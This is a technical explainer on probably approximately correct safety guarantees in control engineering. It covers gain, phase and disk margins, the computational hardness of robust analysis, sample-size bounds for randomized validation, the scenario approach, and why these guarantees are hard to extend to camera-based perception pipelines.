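# Probably approximately correct safety guarantees in control, and why they are hard to extend to cameras and other high-dimensional sensors

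## Feedback, safety margins and the meaning of "probably approximately correct"

A probably approximately correct (PAC) safety guarantee is a claim, made with a stated confidence, that a controller will meet its safety requirement in all but a small fraction of new cases. An engineer establishes it by randomly sampling whatever is uncertain about the machine, such as its load or the grip of its tyres, and testing the controller on each sample. The method combines the safety margin, long used in control engineering, with a theory of learning from examples that dates from 1984. It works well where a few physical quantities account for the uncertainty, but it is much harder to apply to a machine that steers by camera, whose software must first extract a position from millions of pixel values.

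### Feedback in a car that keeps its lane

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state is the few numbers that determine how it will move next, such as position and speed. A sensor measures some or all of the state, and a controller, usually a program, computes an action from the measurement. The action changes the plant's motion, the sensor measures the result, and the controller acts again. The plant, sensor and controller form a closed loop. This feedback corrects for disturbances that nobody predicted, but a correction that is too strong or too late can push the plant further off target and make the next correction larger still. If the deviations keep growing, the loop is unstable.

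A simplified car shows the arithmetic. Let x(k) be the car's offset from the lane centre, in metres, at time step k, and let u(k) be the steering correction:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

The number a describes what happens to an offset that nobody corrects. With a = 0.8 it shrinks by a fifth at each step, and with a = 1.4 it grows by 40 percent. Load, tyres and road surface all affect a, and the engineer knows only that it lies somewhere in [0.8, 1.4]. The controller steers against half the offset, u = −0.5·x, so the closed loop obeys

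x(k+1) = (a − 0.5)·x(k)

The offset shrinks towards zero whenever the factor a − 0.5 lies strictly between −1 and 1. Over the range of a, this factor runs from 0.3 to 0.9. A car that starts half a metre off centre is therefore 0.15 metres off after one step in the best case and 0.45 metres off in the worst. In the worst case, the error takes seven steps to halve. The margin to instability is at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for every value of a in the range, so the upper end of the range could rise from 1.4 to 1.5 before some car failed to return to the centre.

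A car with a stable control loop can still leave its lane before it settles. Engineers therefore also specify a safe set, which is the set of states the system must not leave. Here it could be all offsets below one metre.

### Gain, phase and worst-case margins

The safety margin of a loop is the amount of error or change it can tolerate before it becomes unstable or leaves its safe set. Classical control measures it with two numbers, the gain margin and the phase margin. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines both by inserting an extra factor into the loop. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the strength of the response can be multiplied while the loop stays stable. The phase margin is the largest shift in the timing of an oscillation, in degrees of a cycle, at which the loop stays stable. Delays in sensors and processors cause such shifts.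 A typical requirement is a gain margin of 6 decibels either way, a doubling or a halving, and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

In the lane example at a = 1.4, the steering response can weaken to 0.8 of its design strength before the offset stops shrinking. The loop also stays stable if the controller uses measurements that are two steps old, but at three steps the car weaves across the lane in growing swings.

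The classical gain and phase margins each measure how much one quantity can change while the other stays fixed, but real machines differ from their models in both at once. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that match the design model at low frequencies but differ from it in both gain and phase at higher ones. They also construct a loop that has 45 degrees of phase margin and tolerates gain multipliers from 0.2 to 2.1, yet becomes unstable under a small combined change in gain and phase. Hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this problem, but numerical optimisation can produce it by improving both classical margins while making the loop less robust to combined changes. The disk margin accounts for combined changes by letting gain and phase vary together over a disk of complex numbers. A disk that spans gain multipliers from 0.5 to 2 also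 includes phase shifts of up to about 37 degrees.

Robust control, which began to take shape in the late 1970s, extends the idea to any number of uncertain quantities. The engineer describes everything unknown as a set of possible perturbations and looks for the smallest one that destabilises the loop. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (Chen and Zhou, 1999) defines the stability margin as the size of that perturbation. In the lane example, the smallest destabilising change from the middle of the range, a = 1.1, is 0.4. The known uncertainty accounts for 0.3 of that, which leaves the margin of 0.1.

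### The two probabilities in a PAC guarantee

The phrase "probably approximately correct" comes from machine learning. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps without being explicitly programmed. In the framework that grew from this work, a learner receives random examples and produces a rule. The rule is approximately correct if it errs on only a small fraction of new examples. "Probably" means that the learner must produce such a rule with high probability, rather than always, because an unlucky batch of examples can mislead any learner.

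Control theory replaces the learned rule with a controller and the examples with random versions of the plant. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, define a controller's probability of violation, V, as the probability that a newly drawn case breaks the design specification. A PAC guarantee is then the statement

Pr{ V ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability runs over the batches of samples that the engineer might have drawn. The failure probability ε concerns the next car. The confidence parameter δ concerns the certificate itself: it is the probability that the samples were so unrepresentative that the bound V ≤ ε is false.

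Suppose the specification requires the offset to shrink by at least 15 percent at every step, so a − 0.5 may not exceed 0.85 and any car with a above 1.35 fails. If a is uniformly distributed over its range, V is 0.05/0.6, or one car in twelve. This value is fixed, even if nobody knows it. An engineer who does not know the distribution tests ten cars. All ten pass with probability (11/12)^10, about 42 percent. If the engineer certifies ε = 0.05 whenever all ten cars pass, about 42 percent of batches will therefore lead to a false certificate, and the engineer could not tell from the ten results that it was false. Testing more cars lowers that chance, at a rate given by a short formula.

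ε and δ are not interchangeable. If a thousand teams each draw their own samples and certify the same controller with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, then on average at most one team has a false certificate, and that team's bound on V can be wrong by any amount. Alamo and colleagues use "confidence" for δ, while Chen and Zhou use it for 1 − δ, so a confidence of 0.001 in one paper can be a confidence of 0.999 in another.

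Most PAC bounds assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the engineer draws each one separately from a single fixed distribution. They also assume that the cases the system meets in use come from that same distribution. A thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive violate both assumptions. Each frame closely resembles the one before it, so the frames carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent samples, and they include no examples of the rainy nights in which the car may also have to drive.

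Even with perfect sampling, a PAC guarantee holds only on average. It bounds how often errors occur across a distribution but allows large errors at particular points. The margin of 0.1 in the lane example is a pointwise guarantee, because it holds at every value of a in the stated region. This difference matters when failures are concentrated. The one-in-twelve failures above all occur in cars with a above 1.35, and a car with a = 1.38 breaks the specification at every step of every journey. Similarly, software that locates the lane correctly in 99 percent of images can fail repeatedly on a single stretch of road, if the remaining one percent of images all come from there.

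### Why control theory turned to random samples

A pointwise guarantee is preferable, and for one uncertain number it takes very little computation. The computation grows steeply when a plant has several state variables and its matrix of coefficients has many uncertain entries. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) collects the results. A computer can test one known matrix for stability in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Testing a family of matrices, where each entry may lie anywhere in its own interval, is NP-hard. A polynomial-time test that worked for every such family would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of combinatorial problems. Nobody has found such algorithms, and most computer scientists believe that none exist. The problem stays NP-hard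 even when only some entries of one row and one column vary. Twenty-five uncertain entries have more than 33 million combinations of extreme values, and even if the matrix is stable at all of them and along every edge between them, other matrices in the family may be unstable.

Even a small change can turn an easy stability problem into a hard one. The stability of a linear plant depends on the roots of a polynomial. If each coefficient varies independently in an interval, Kharitonov's 1978 theorem reduces the whole family to four test polynomials. If the coefficients contain products of two uncertain parameters, the problem is NP-hard, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis give a short proof. It starts with a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least K clauses of the form "p or q". Each variable becomes an uncertain parameter between 0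 and 1, and each clause becomes the expression p + q − pq, which equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. The sum A of these expressions counts the satisfied clauses, and it reaches its maximum with every parameter at 0 or 1. The polynomial s + K − A has a single root, A − K. The family is stable exactly when that root is always negative, which means that no assignment satisfies at least K clauses, so a fast stability test would also solve the puzzle quickly.

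The general margin of robust control is also hard to compute. Engineers compute it through the structured singular value, μ, which is the inverse of the size of the smallest destabilising perturbation of a given structure. Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, proved that deciding whether μ exceeds a threshold is NP-hard when some of the uncertain quantities are real numbers, such as masses and friction coefficients. Design can be hard even when the plant is fully known. Löfberg (2026), in *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any constant feedback from the measured outputs stabilises such a plant, a question that Blondel and Tsitsiklis had left open.

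NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so a particular problem may still be tractable. Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that engineers routinely solve many NP-hard problems in practice. For μ, the usual approach is to compute upper and lower bounds, which *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) describes as the focus of research in the area.

Computable bounds are often conservative because a relaxation replaces the true set of uncertainties with a larger, simpler set, which can contain plants that do not exist. In the lane example, suppose the effect of steering also varies, so that the closed-loop factor is a − 0.5·b, and that a and b are always equal because both depend on speed in the same way. The factor is then 0.5·a, which never exceeds 0.7, so the true margin is 0.3. An analysis that lets a and b vary separately over [0.8, 1.4] must allow for a = 1.4 with b = 0.8, which gives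 a factor of exactly 1, so it cannot certify any margin. In a physical example in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025), the worst-case method failed to produce any safety controller, while a method that used the distribution of the disturbance succeeded.

Alamo and colleagues give both hardness and conservatism as reasons to sample. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces is another reason. *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* (Garatti and Campi, 2013) considers ten uncertain parameters that range over a ten-dimensional box. The region where every parameter lies in the lower half of its range stretches from a corner to the centre of the box, yet it holds less than 0.1 percent of the volume. If the troublesome plants all lie in such a small region, a worst-case design gives up performance everywhere to protect against parameter combinations that almost never occur.

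A probabilistic margin requires someone to supply a distribution. *The uniform distribution* (Barmish and Lagoa, 1997) partly answers this objection. It considers independent parameters, each with a density that is symmetric about its nominal value and never increases away from it, and shows that the uniform distribution gives the most pessimistic answer for certain stability problems. Even under that distribution, a system could often far exceed its classical margins with a surprisingly small risk of instability. For some uncertainties, worst-case analysis gives no useful answer. If *a* follows a bell curve with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.1, it has no upper limit, so no hard guarantee of stability is possible, although *a* exceeds 1.5 only about three times in 100,000. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025) traces the development of probabilistic robust control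 to random uncertainties like this one.

Only part of the field adopted probabilistic guarantees. Garatti and Campi recall that robust control began with a concern for stability, where engineers did not accept a probabilistic compromise. This reluctance is well founded, because ε measures how often failures occur but not how severe they are.

### From a camera image to a steering command

So far the controller has received the offset x directly. A car with a camera has to estimate it through a perception pipeline. A perception map, usually a neural network trained on example images, turns each camera image into an estimate of the state, and the controller computes its steering command from that estimate. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) model this pipeline for a dashboard camera as z = q(x) and p(z) = C·x + e. Here x is the car's position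 and speed, q is the unknown process that produces the image z from x, p is the perception map, C·x is the part of the state that the controller needs, and e is the error. On this view, the camera and the network together act as a noisy sensor, and safety depends on how large e can become inside the closed loop.

A sensor is high-dimensional if each measurement contains many separate values. The lane offset is a single number, while a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, contains 6,220,800. Checking every combination of ten settings per value would take ten tests for the offset. For the image, the number of tests would be more than six million digits long.

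## Certifying a fixed controller by random sampling

Ten cars that passed the test were too few to certify the lane controller. The number that suffices depends only on ε and δ. The engineer fixes the controller, writes down the requirement and chooses a probability distribution for the uncertain quantities. A computer then draws N plants independently from that distribution and tests the controller in closed loop with each one. The engineer reports either the number of failures or the worst margin among the samples. The controller must be final before the first draw, because a controller chosen using the samples needs a larger bound.

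### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the controller's true failure probability V is greater than ε. A random plant then passes with probability below 1 − ε. Because the draws are independent, all N plants pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. This is the chance that an unacceptable controller gets through, and the engineer wants it to be at most δ:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and solving for N gives

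N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For small ε the denominator is close to ε, so N is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 1,375 samples. If all 1,375 plants pass, the engineer can state with confidence 0.999999 that a new plant has at most a 1% chance of failing.

Certifying a lower failure probability takes many more samples than raising the confidence. Reducing δ a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, raises the required number of samples only to 2,062, but reducing ε tenfold, to 0.001, raises it to 13,809. This test is therefore not practical for certifying failure rates near 10⁻⁹.

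In the lane example, with ε = 0.05, ten passing cars give only δ = 0.95^10, or about 0.60. To reach δ = 10⁻⁶, the engineer needs 270 passing cars. The controller that fails in one car in twelve has about a six in a hundred billion chance of passing all 270 tests.

Engineers had tested controllers on random plants before, but without a rule for how many to draw. Two papers at the same conference in December 1996 independently supplied one: *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene) and *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity* (Khargonekar and Tikku). Their results let engineers avoid the NP-hard problem by accepting high confidence in place of a worst-case guarantee, since each test is quick and the number of tests does not grow with the number of uncertain entries. In a 1997 report to the US Air Force's research office,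 *Robust Control and Robust Identification*, Khargonekar suggested that the work might start a trend towards a more "experimental" robust control theory.

### When some samples fail

A single failure leaves the zero-failure test without a certificate. An engineer who wants an answer in every case can estimate V by the fraction of samples that fail. Hoeffding's inequality, which control papers often call the Chernoff bound, guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that this fraction lies within ε of V if

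N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating V to within ε takes 72,544 samples for the same ε and δ, about 53 times as many as the zero-failure test. The estimate has to be accurate for every possible V, including V = 0.5, where the observed fraction has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. Halving that standard deviation takes four times as many samples, so the count grows as 1/ε². The zero-failure test only has to detect controllers with V above ε. Such a controller fails more than once in every 1/ε draws on average, so a modest multiple of 1/ε draws is enough. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016), which analyses a satellite's control system, uses the smaller bound to estimate worst-case performance and the larger one to estimate probabilities such as that of instability.

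Between these two tests lies one that tolerates up to m failures. It requires

Σ (i = 0 to m) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The left side is the probability that a controller with V = ε fails at most m times in N tests, and with m = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. Alamo and colleagues show that the condition holds whenever

N ≥ (1/ε) · (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m · ln(1/δ)))

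At ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this formula gives 2,008 samples for one tolerated failure and 4,044 for ten.

The tolerance matters because the zero-failure test rejects many acceptable controllers. Suppose *a* follows a bell curve with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The lane controller then fails in about 0.6 percent of cars, which is below the limit ε = 0.01. But it would get through 1,375 cars without a failure only about once in 5,000 attempts. A test that allows up to 210 failures in 30,000 cars gives the same certificate, and this controller would pass it about 96 percent of the time.

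The engineer does not have to choose m in advance. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) fix the number of fresh samples, count the failures and report the largest failure probability at which that many failures or fewer would still occur with probability at least δ. In one example, they computed a tube meant to contain a system's trajectories and tested it on 1,500 new ones. Of these, 138 (9.2 percent) left the tube, and the certified bound was 14.4 percent at δ = 10⁻⁹. The bound is almost exactly tight, meaning that it is false for about a fraction δ of sample batches.

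### Repairing the controller and testing again

An engineer whose controller fails will usually adjust it and run the test again. Each repetition gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck, so after a hundred attempts the probability of at least one false certificate could approach 100δ. Alamo and colleagues control this risk with sequential probabilistic validation, which divides δ among the attempts. One choice gives attempt k the share 6/(π²k²). These shares add up to one over an endless series of attempts, so the total risk never exceeds δ. If the test tolerates no failures, attempt k needs

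M(k) = ln(π²k²/(6δ)) / ε

samples, rounded up. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ that is 1,432 for the first attempt, 1,892 for the tenth and 2,353 for the hundredth. Every attempt needs new samples, because a controller repaired in response to the old ones is no longer independent of them.

Alamo and colleagues prove that this strict version may never end if every available controller fails in some cases, because it may reject all of them, including those that satisfy ε. For example, if each candidate failed in 0.6 percent of cases, the chance of any ever passing would be below two in a thousand by their bound, however many attempts the engineer made. They fix this by letting the number of tolerated failures rise from one attempt to the next.

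### What the smallest sampled margin certifies

An engineer can also record each plant's margin and report the smallest. In the lane example the margin is 1.5 − *a*. With *a* uniform over [0.8, 1.4], the smallest margin among 1,375 cars is typically about 0.1004. The engineer can then certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a fraction ε of new cars have a smaller margin. Alamo and colleagues treat this as probabilistic worst-case performance, and the proof is the same as before. One percent of the cars have margins below 0.106, and the chance that none of the 1,375 samples falls in that group is about 10⁻⁶.

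The true worst-case margin is 0.1, and the certificate does not limit how far above it the sampled value can be. The two are nearly equal here because the cars are spread evenly up to a = 1.4. Suppose instead that one car in 2,000 carries a heavy load and has a = 1.4, while the rest have a between 0.8 and 1.2. About half of all batches of 1,375 would contain no heavy car, and from such a batch the engineer would report a margin of about 0.3. The certificate would still be true, since far fewer than one percent of cars have a smaller margin, but the heavy cars would have only a third of the reported margin.

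In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu give a numerical example that shows both the benefit and the danger of random sampling. Their system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. It loses stability when the first parameter equals 0.01, so a box of only stable plants around the nominal plant cannot extend past that value. They drew 4,603 plants from the full range, enough for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, and all were stable. Accepting this small risk enlarged the permitted region by a factor of at least 6.25 million in volume, or 50 along each side. But the enlarged region contains plants that are not stable, on a slice so thin that random draws never hit it. One sign of this was that the slowest mode of the least stable sample decayed at a rate of only about 0.000004.

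Some margins, such as the stability margin as Chen and Zhou define it, need more draws because only those that destabilise the loop count towards the sample size. If two percent of draws destabilise the loop, collecting 1,375 of them takes 68,750 draws on average.

### Why the number of uncertain quantities does not matter

The derivation of the zero-failure bound treats each test as the toss of a biased coin, so (1 − ε)^N depends only on the bias and the number of tosses, not on how many quantities in the plant are uncertain. *Tube-Based Zonotopic Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Russo and Proutiere, 2022) compares sampling with worst-case design for a linear plant whose matrices are known only to lie in a certain set. With five state variables and one input, a box around that set has 2^30 corners, more than a billion, and a worst-case design method has to check them all. The paper's sampling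 test of a fixed feedback gain, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, needs 1,146 sampled plants regardless of the number of state variables.

Random testing of a finished car with a camera takes 1,375 drives at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the same number as in the one-number lane example, provided that each drive is an independent draw from the conditions of use. A million-pixel input does not by itself raise the number of tests, but it can make each test harder to run, because someone has to record or simulate realistic images. It also makes the distribution of driving conditions harder to specify.

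The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension when an engineer wants to turn the average guarantee into a pointwise one. Dietrich and colleagues show this with a requirement h(x) ≤ 0, where x is uniformly distributed in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and h changes by at most L per unit of distance. They construct a cone-shaped peak that violates the requirement in only a fraction ε of the ball but reaches a height of L·ε^(1/d). With ε = 0.01, the peak is 0.01·L in one dimension, 0.63·L in ten and 0.95·L in a hundred. The peak gets higher because a ball with one percent of the volume has a larger radius in higher dimensions, reaching 63 percent of the full radius in ten dimensions. Guaranteeing that no violation exceeds a height γ takes at least (L/γ)^d samples, which is ten billion for γ = L/10 in ten dimensions.

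Bai and colleagues had already warned that the sampled maximum may not be close to the true maximum, and that getting close generally requires exponentially many samples. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) recommends using optimisation rather than random sampling to find the largest error of a neural-network controller. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) describe a PAC bound as the strongest guarantee that trajectory data alone can support. They recommend testing on fresh samples when an engineer wants a tight bound with few assumptions beyond i.i.d. data.

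### The choice of distribution

The failure probability depends on the distribution of plants, which the engineer chooses. Bai and colleagues point out that it is 0 if the distribution excludes every plant on which the controller fails, and 1 if it includes only those plants. Less extreme choices also change the result. The same lane controller fails in 8.3 percent of cars under the uniform distribution and in 0.6 percent under the bell curve.

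The uncertain quantities may not be random, but *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) notes, following Khargonekar and Tikku, that an engineer can still treat them as random for the test. Under a uniform distribution, ε then measures the share of possible plants that fail, not how often a particular machine will fail.

Worst-case analysis also depends on the chosen range of uncertainty. The pointwise margin of 0.1, for example, does not cover a car with a = 1.6. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) argues that a worst-case design can even be riskier than a probabilistic one. Within its stated range, however, a worst-case proof covers every case, while a PAC guarantee leaves some uncovered. A machine rarely encounters those cases by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

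### Deciding whether a sample passes

The bound also assumes that we can tell whether each sample passes. For a known linear plant, a computer can determine stability exactly from the matrix. For nonlinear plants with disturbances, *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) notes that deciding whether a controller keeps all trajectories admissible is intractable in general. The paper instead simulates the closed loop for a fixed time and records a number, such as the largest constraint violation. Each random draw must therefore specify everything that determines the run, including the starting state and the disturbances.

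A pass in such a test covers only the simulated period. A car with a = 1.51 has a closed-loop factor of 1.01, so it is unstable, but it takes 70 steps to drift from half a metre off centre to one metre. A 50-step simulation from there would count it as safe.

Computing power now allows large tests of this kind. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) validates a learned controller on 150,000 independent closed-loop experiments, using one indicator for the constraints and another for stability. For a single requirement and δ = 10⁻⁶, 150,000 passes with no failures would support an ε of about 0.00009.

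Separate certificates for several requirements do not amount to a joint certificate. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) states that each of its indicators is likely to stay within its certified level, but that the method does not guarantee all of them will do so in the same run. With three requirements at ε = 0.01 each, up to three percent of runs could violate at least one. An engineer who needs a joint guarantee can count a run as a failure if it violates any requirement. The zero-failure bound then covers all the requirements together, with no additional samples.

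## Designing a controller from samples

The zero-failure bound no longer holds once the engineer uses the sampled cars to design the lane controller. Suppose the steering correction is u = −g·x, so that a car's closed-loop factor is a − g. The engineer measures N cars, then chooses the gain g and a promised factor r so that |a − g| ≤ r for every measured car, with r as small as possible. The best gain lies midway between the smallest and largest measured values of a, and r is half the distance between them. All measured cars pass by construction, so their passing is not evidence about new cars. With two measured cars, on average two thirds of new cars have |a − g| > r.

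The zero-failure bound came from multiplying the pass probabilities of N independent tests of one controller, which is not valid here because the controller depends on the samples. If the engineer chooses from a list of M controllers fixed before sampling, the chance that any of them has V above ε and still passes all N tests is at most M·(1 − ε)^N. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a list of a million candidates requires 2,750 samples, twice the 1,375 for a single controller. But a gain can take any value in an interval, so the list is infinite and this bound no longer gives a finite sample size.

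### Bounds that hold for every controller at once

Vapnik and Chervonenkis handled infinite families in 1971 by counting outcomes instead of controllers. On a set of sampled plants, each controller produces a pattern of passes and failures. A family of controllers shatters the set if it can produce every possible pattern on it. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, h, is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. In the lane example, each choice of g and r passes on the cars whose a lies in one interval. For any two cars with different values of a, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. For three cars, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

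When h is finite, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with N, and a version of the argument for finite lists works again. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities*, give a sample size for a controller that passes every sample:

N ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/δ) + h·ln(40/ε))

The lane design needs 15,895 cars at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ by this formula. If the engineer wants the observed failure rate to be within ε of the true rate for every controller in the family, the design needs about 463,000.

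Vidyasagar brought this theory into control around 2000. According to Chamanbaz and colleagues, this involved showing that the theory applies to uncertain plants and using its bounds to calculate how many samples to draw. Vidyasagar and Blondel bounded the VC dimension for several stabilisation problems, including the stability of interval matrices, for which the worst-case test is NP-hard. As with a fixed controller, the number of samples does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters, so synthesis became tractable in principle. Finding a controller that passes the samples can still be computationally hard.

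Many design problems in control ask for design variables that make a certain symmetric matrix positive definite. In a linear matrix inequality the entries depend linearly on the design variables, and in a bilinear one they also contain products of two variables, which usually makes the problem nonconvex. For d design variables and a matrix with n rows, Chamanbaz and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most

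2d · log₂(4e·n²)

They applied this to the joint of a robot arm with six uncertain parameters, 13 design variables and n = 11. The VC dimension is at most 269, and the formula requires 1.13 million samples at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Because each sample adds a matrix constraint to the optimisation, they designed on a small batch, validated the result on fresh samples, and enlarged the batch whenever validation failed. Over 100 runs, the final round used on average 1,277 design samples and 2,687 validation samples, with the same ε and δ. The guarantee came mainly from the fresh samples, and the VC bound only limited the size of the design batch.

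The one advantage of uniform bounds is that they cover whatever controller the solver returns, including a poor local optimum. But they must also guard against the worst controller in the family, which makes them conservative. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes such bounds as often loose or even vacuous, and as unsuitable for safety-critical design.

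### The scenario approach

Calafiore and Campi introduced a more economical method in the mid-2000s. It bounds the failure probability of only one controller, the one that the optimisation returns, and in its original form it requires the design problem to be convex. Roughly, this means that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The engineer collects the d design variables in a vector θ, draws N plants w₁, …, w_N, and solves

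minimise c(θ) subject to f(θ, wᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

where c is the cost and f measures how far a design violates the requirement on a given plant. Both must be convex in θ, but f may depend on the plant in any way. The lane design has this form, with θ = (g, r), cost r and f = |a − g| − r.

*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) defines a support constraint as one whose removal lowers the optimal objective value. In the lane example, the two support constraints come from the cars with the smallest and largest values of *a*. Removing either car lets *r* shrink, while removing any other car changes nothing. A convex program with *d* design variables has at most *d* support constraints, however many plants the engineer samples.

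This limit leads to a guarantee. Suppose d samples determine the design. The other N − d samples had no influence on it, so they act as a fresh test. If V is above ε, the design passes on all of them with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−d). The engineer does not know which d samples will matter, but there are only C(N, d) choices, so the chance of a false certificate is at most C(N, d)·(1 − ε)^(N−d). For ten design variables, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this simple argument requires about 8,900 samples.

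Campi and Garatti proved the exact bound in 2008. If the program has a unique solution, then

Pr{ V > ε } ≤ Σ (i = 0 to d−1) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i)

and the two sides are equal for every problem that always has d support constraints. No bound based only on d, N and ε can therefore be better. The right side is the same expression as in the test of a fixed controller that tolerates d − 1 failures, so each design variable after the first costs as many samples as one more tolerated failure. With d = 1 it reduces to the zero-failure bound.

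The lane design has d = 2 and needs 1,661 cars, about a tenth of the number the VC formula gives. A design with ten variables needs 3,260 samples. If an engineer designed it using only the 1,375 samples that suffice for a fixed controller, the chance of a false certificate could reach 12 percent instead of one in a million.

Engineers often use an explicit formula in place of the exact sum. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, state it as

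N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d)

With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 4,764 samples, 46 percent more than the exact condition. One application of the theory is a predictive controller for a model of a Boeing 747. Each scenario is a sequence of prediction errors drawn at random from a record of the controller's past errors in operation. The certificate therefore applies to errors distributed like those in the record and does not cover a disturbance unlike any the aircraft has met.

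Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024) note in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* that, for a failure probability of ε = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, the explicit formula requires 7,992 samples even with one design variable. The exact condition requires only 2,995. They tighten the constraints by a factor s so that they can draw fewer samples. For normally distributed uncertainty and s = 1.2, this reduces the formula's requirement from 7,992 samples to 969. In a pole-assignment problem at ε = 10⁻⁵, the standard program produced no feasible solution within an hour, while the scaled one took about 65 seconds. However, the saving depends on an assumption about the tails of the distribution, and the theorem behind it holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero. It therefore gives no PAC guarantee at any particular ε, although the designs in their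 experiments failed less often than the target.

Another way to keep the optimisation small is to accept a substantial risk of a bad design and check each design afterwards. Calafiore considers an N so small that each attempt has up to a 40 percent chance of producing a controller with V above ε. With a perfect checker, the engineer would need at most 1.67 attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion. A real checker has to estimate V from fresh samples, so this method reduces the optimisation effort but requires more simulation.

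### Counting the samples that determine the design

The exact bound allows for d support constraints, but many designs depend on fewer. Campi and Garatti's later work counts them after the optimisation. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a paper that presents software for such calculations, call this "wait-and-judge" idea a major turning point in the theory. A support list is a set of samples that reproduces the design by itself and from which no sample can be dropped without changing the design. The complexity k is the size of the smallest support list. The certified failure probability is then ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

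(δ/N) · Σ (m = k to N−1) C(m, k) · t^(m−k) = C(N, k) · t^(N−k)

The value of ε(k) is somewhat above k/N, and the gap shrinks as N grows. If every sample matters, then k = N and ε(N) = 1, so the certificate is worthless.

This theory replaces convexity with three conditions on how the design responds to data. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) states them for problems with several requirements. First, the order of the samples must not affect the design. Second, adding samples that the design already satisfies must leave it unchanged. Third, adding a sample that the design violates must change it. The lane design meets all three, since a new car changes g and r only if its value of a lies outside the range measured so far.

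In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) design a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion. The plant has four state variables and seven uncertain coefficients. They look for a feedback law with a low H₂ cost, which adds up squared deviations and control effort over time. After a change of variables, the problem is convex in 18 unknowns. They draw 2,000 plants and set δ = 10⁻⁷. Only four of the plants determine the solution, which bounds the failure probability at 1.53 percent. The bound based on the 18 design variables would have been about 2.4 percent.

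### Checking a stricter requirement after the design

The certificate covers only the requirement that the optimisation enforced. In the aircraft example, that requirement is a cost of at most 12.04, which Carè and colleagues considered relatively large. They wanted to know how often the controller would achieve a much lower cost. Reusing the 2,000 plants to estimate this seems to repeat the original mistake, because the controller was designed using those plants.

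They attach a counter to the design that records how many of the sampled plants fail the stricter requirement. A new plant leaves both the design and the counter unchanged exactly when it meets both requirements. The design and counter together therefore satisfy the three conditions, although the design alone does not for the stricter requirement. The pair's complexity is at most k plus the number of sampled plants that fail the stricter requirement, and the same function ε(k) gives the certificate.

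When the cost limit was lowered by 20 percent, 71 of the 2,000 plants failed the stricter inequality. The complexity was therefore at most 75, which certifies with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷ that at most 6.94 percent of aircraft drawn from the same distribution would have a cost above 9.63. The same procedure can certify a stability margin that was not part of the optimisation.

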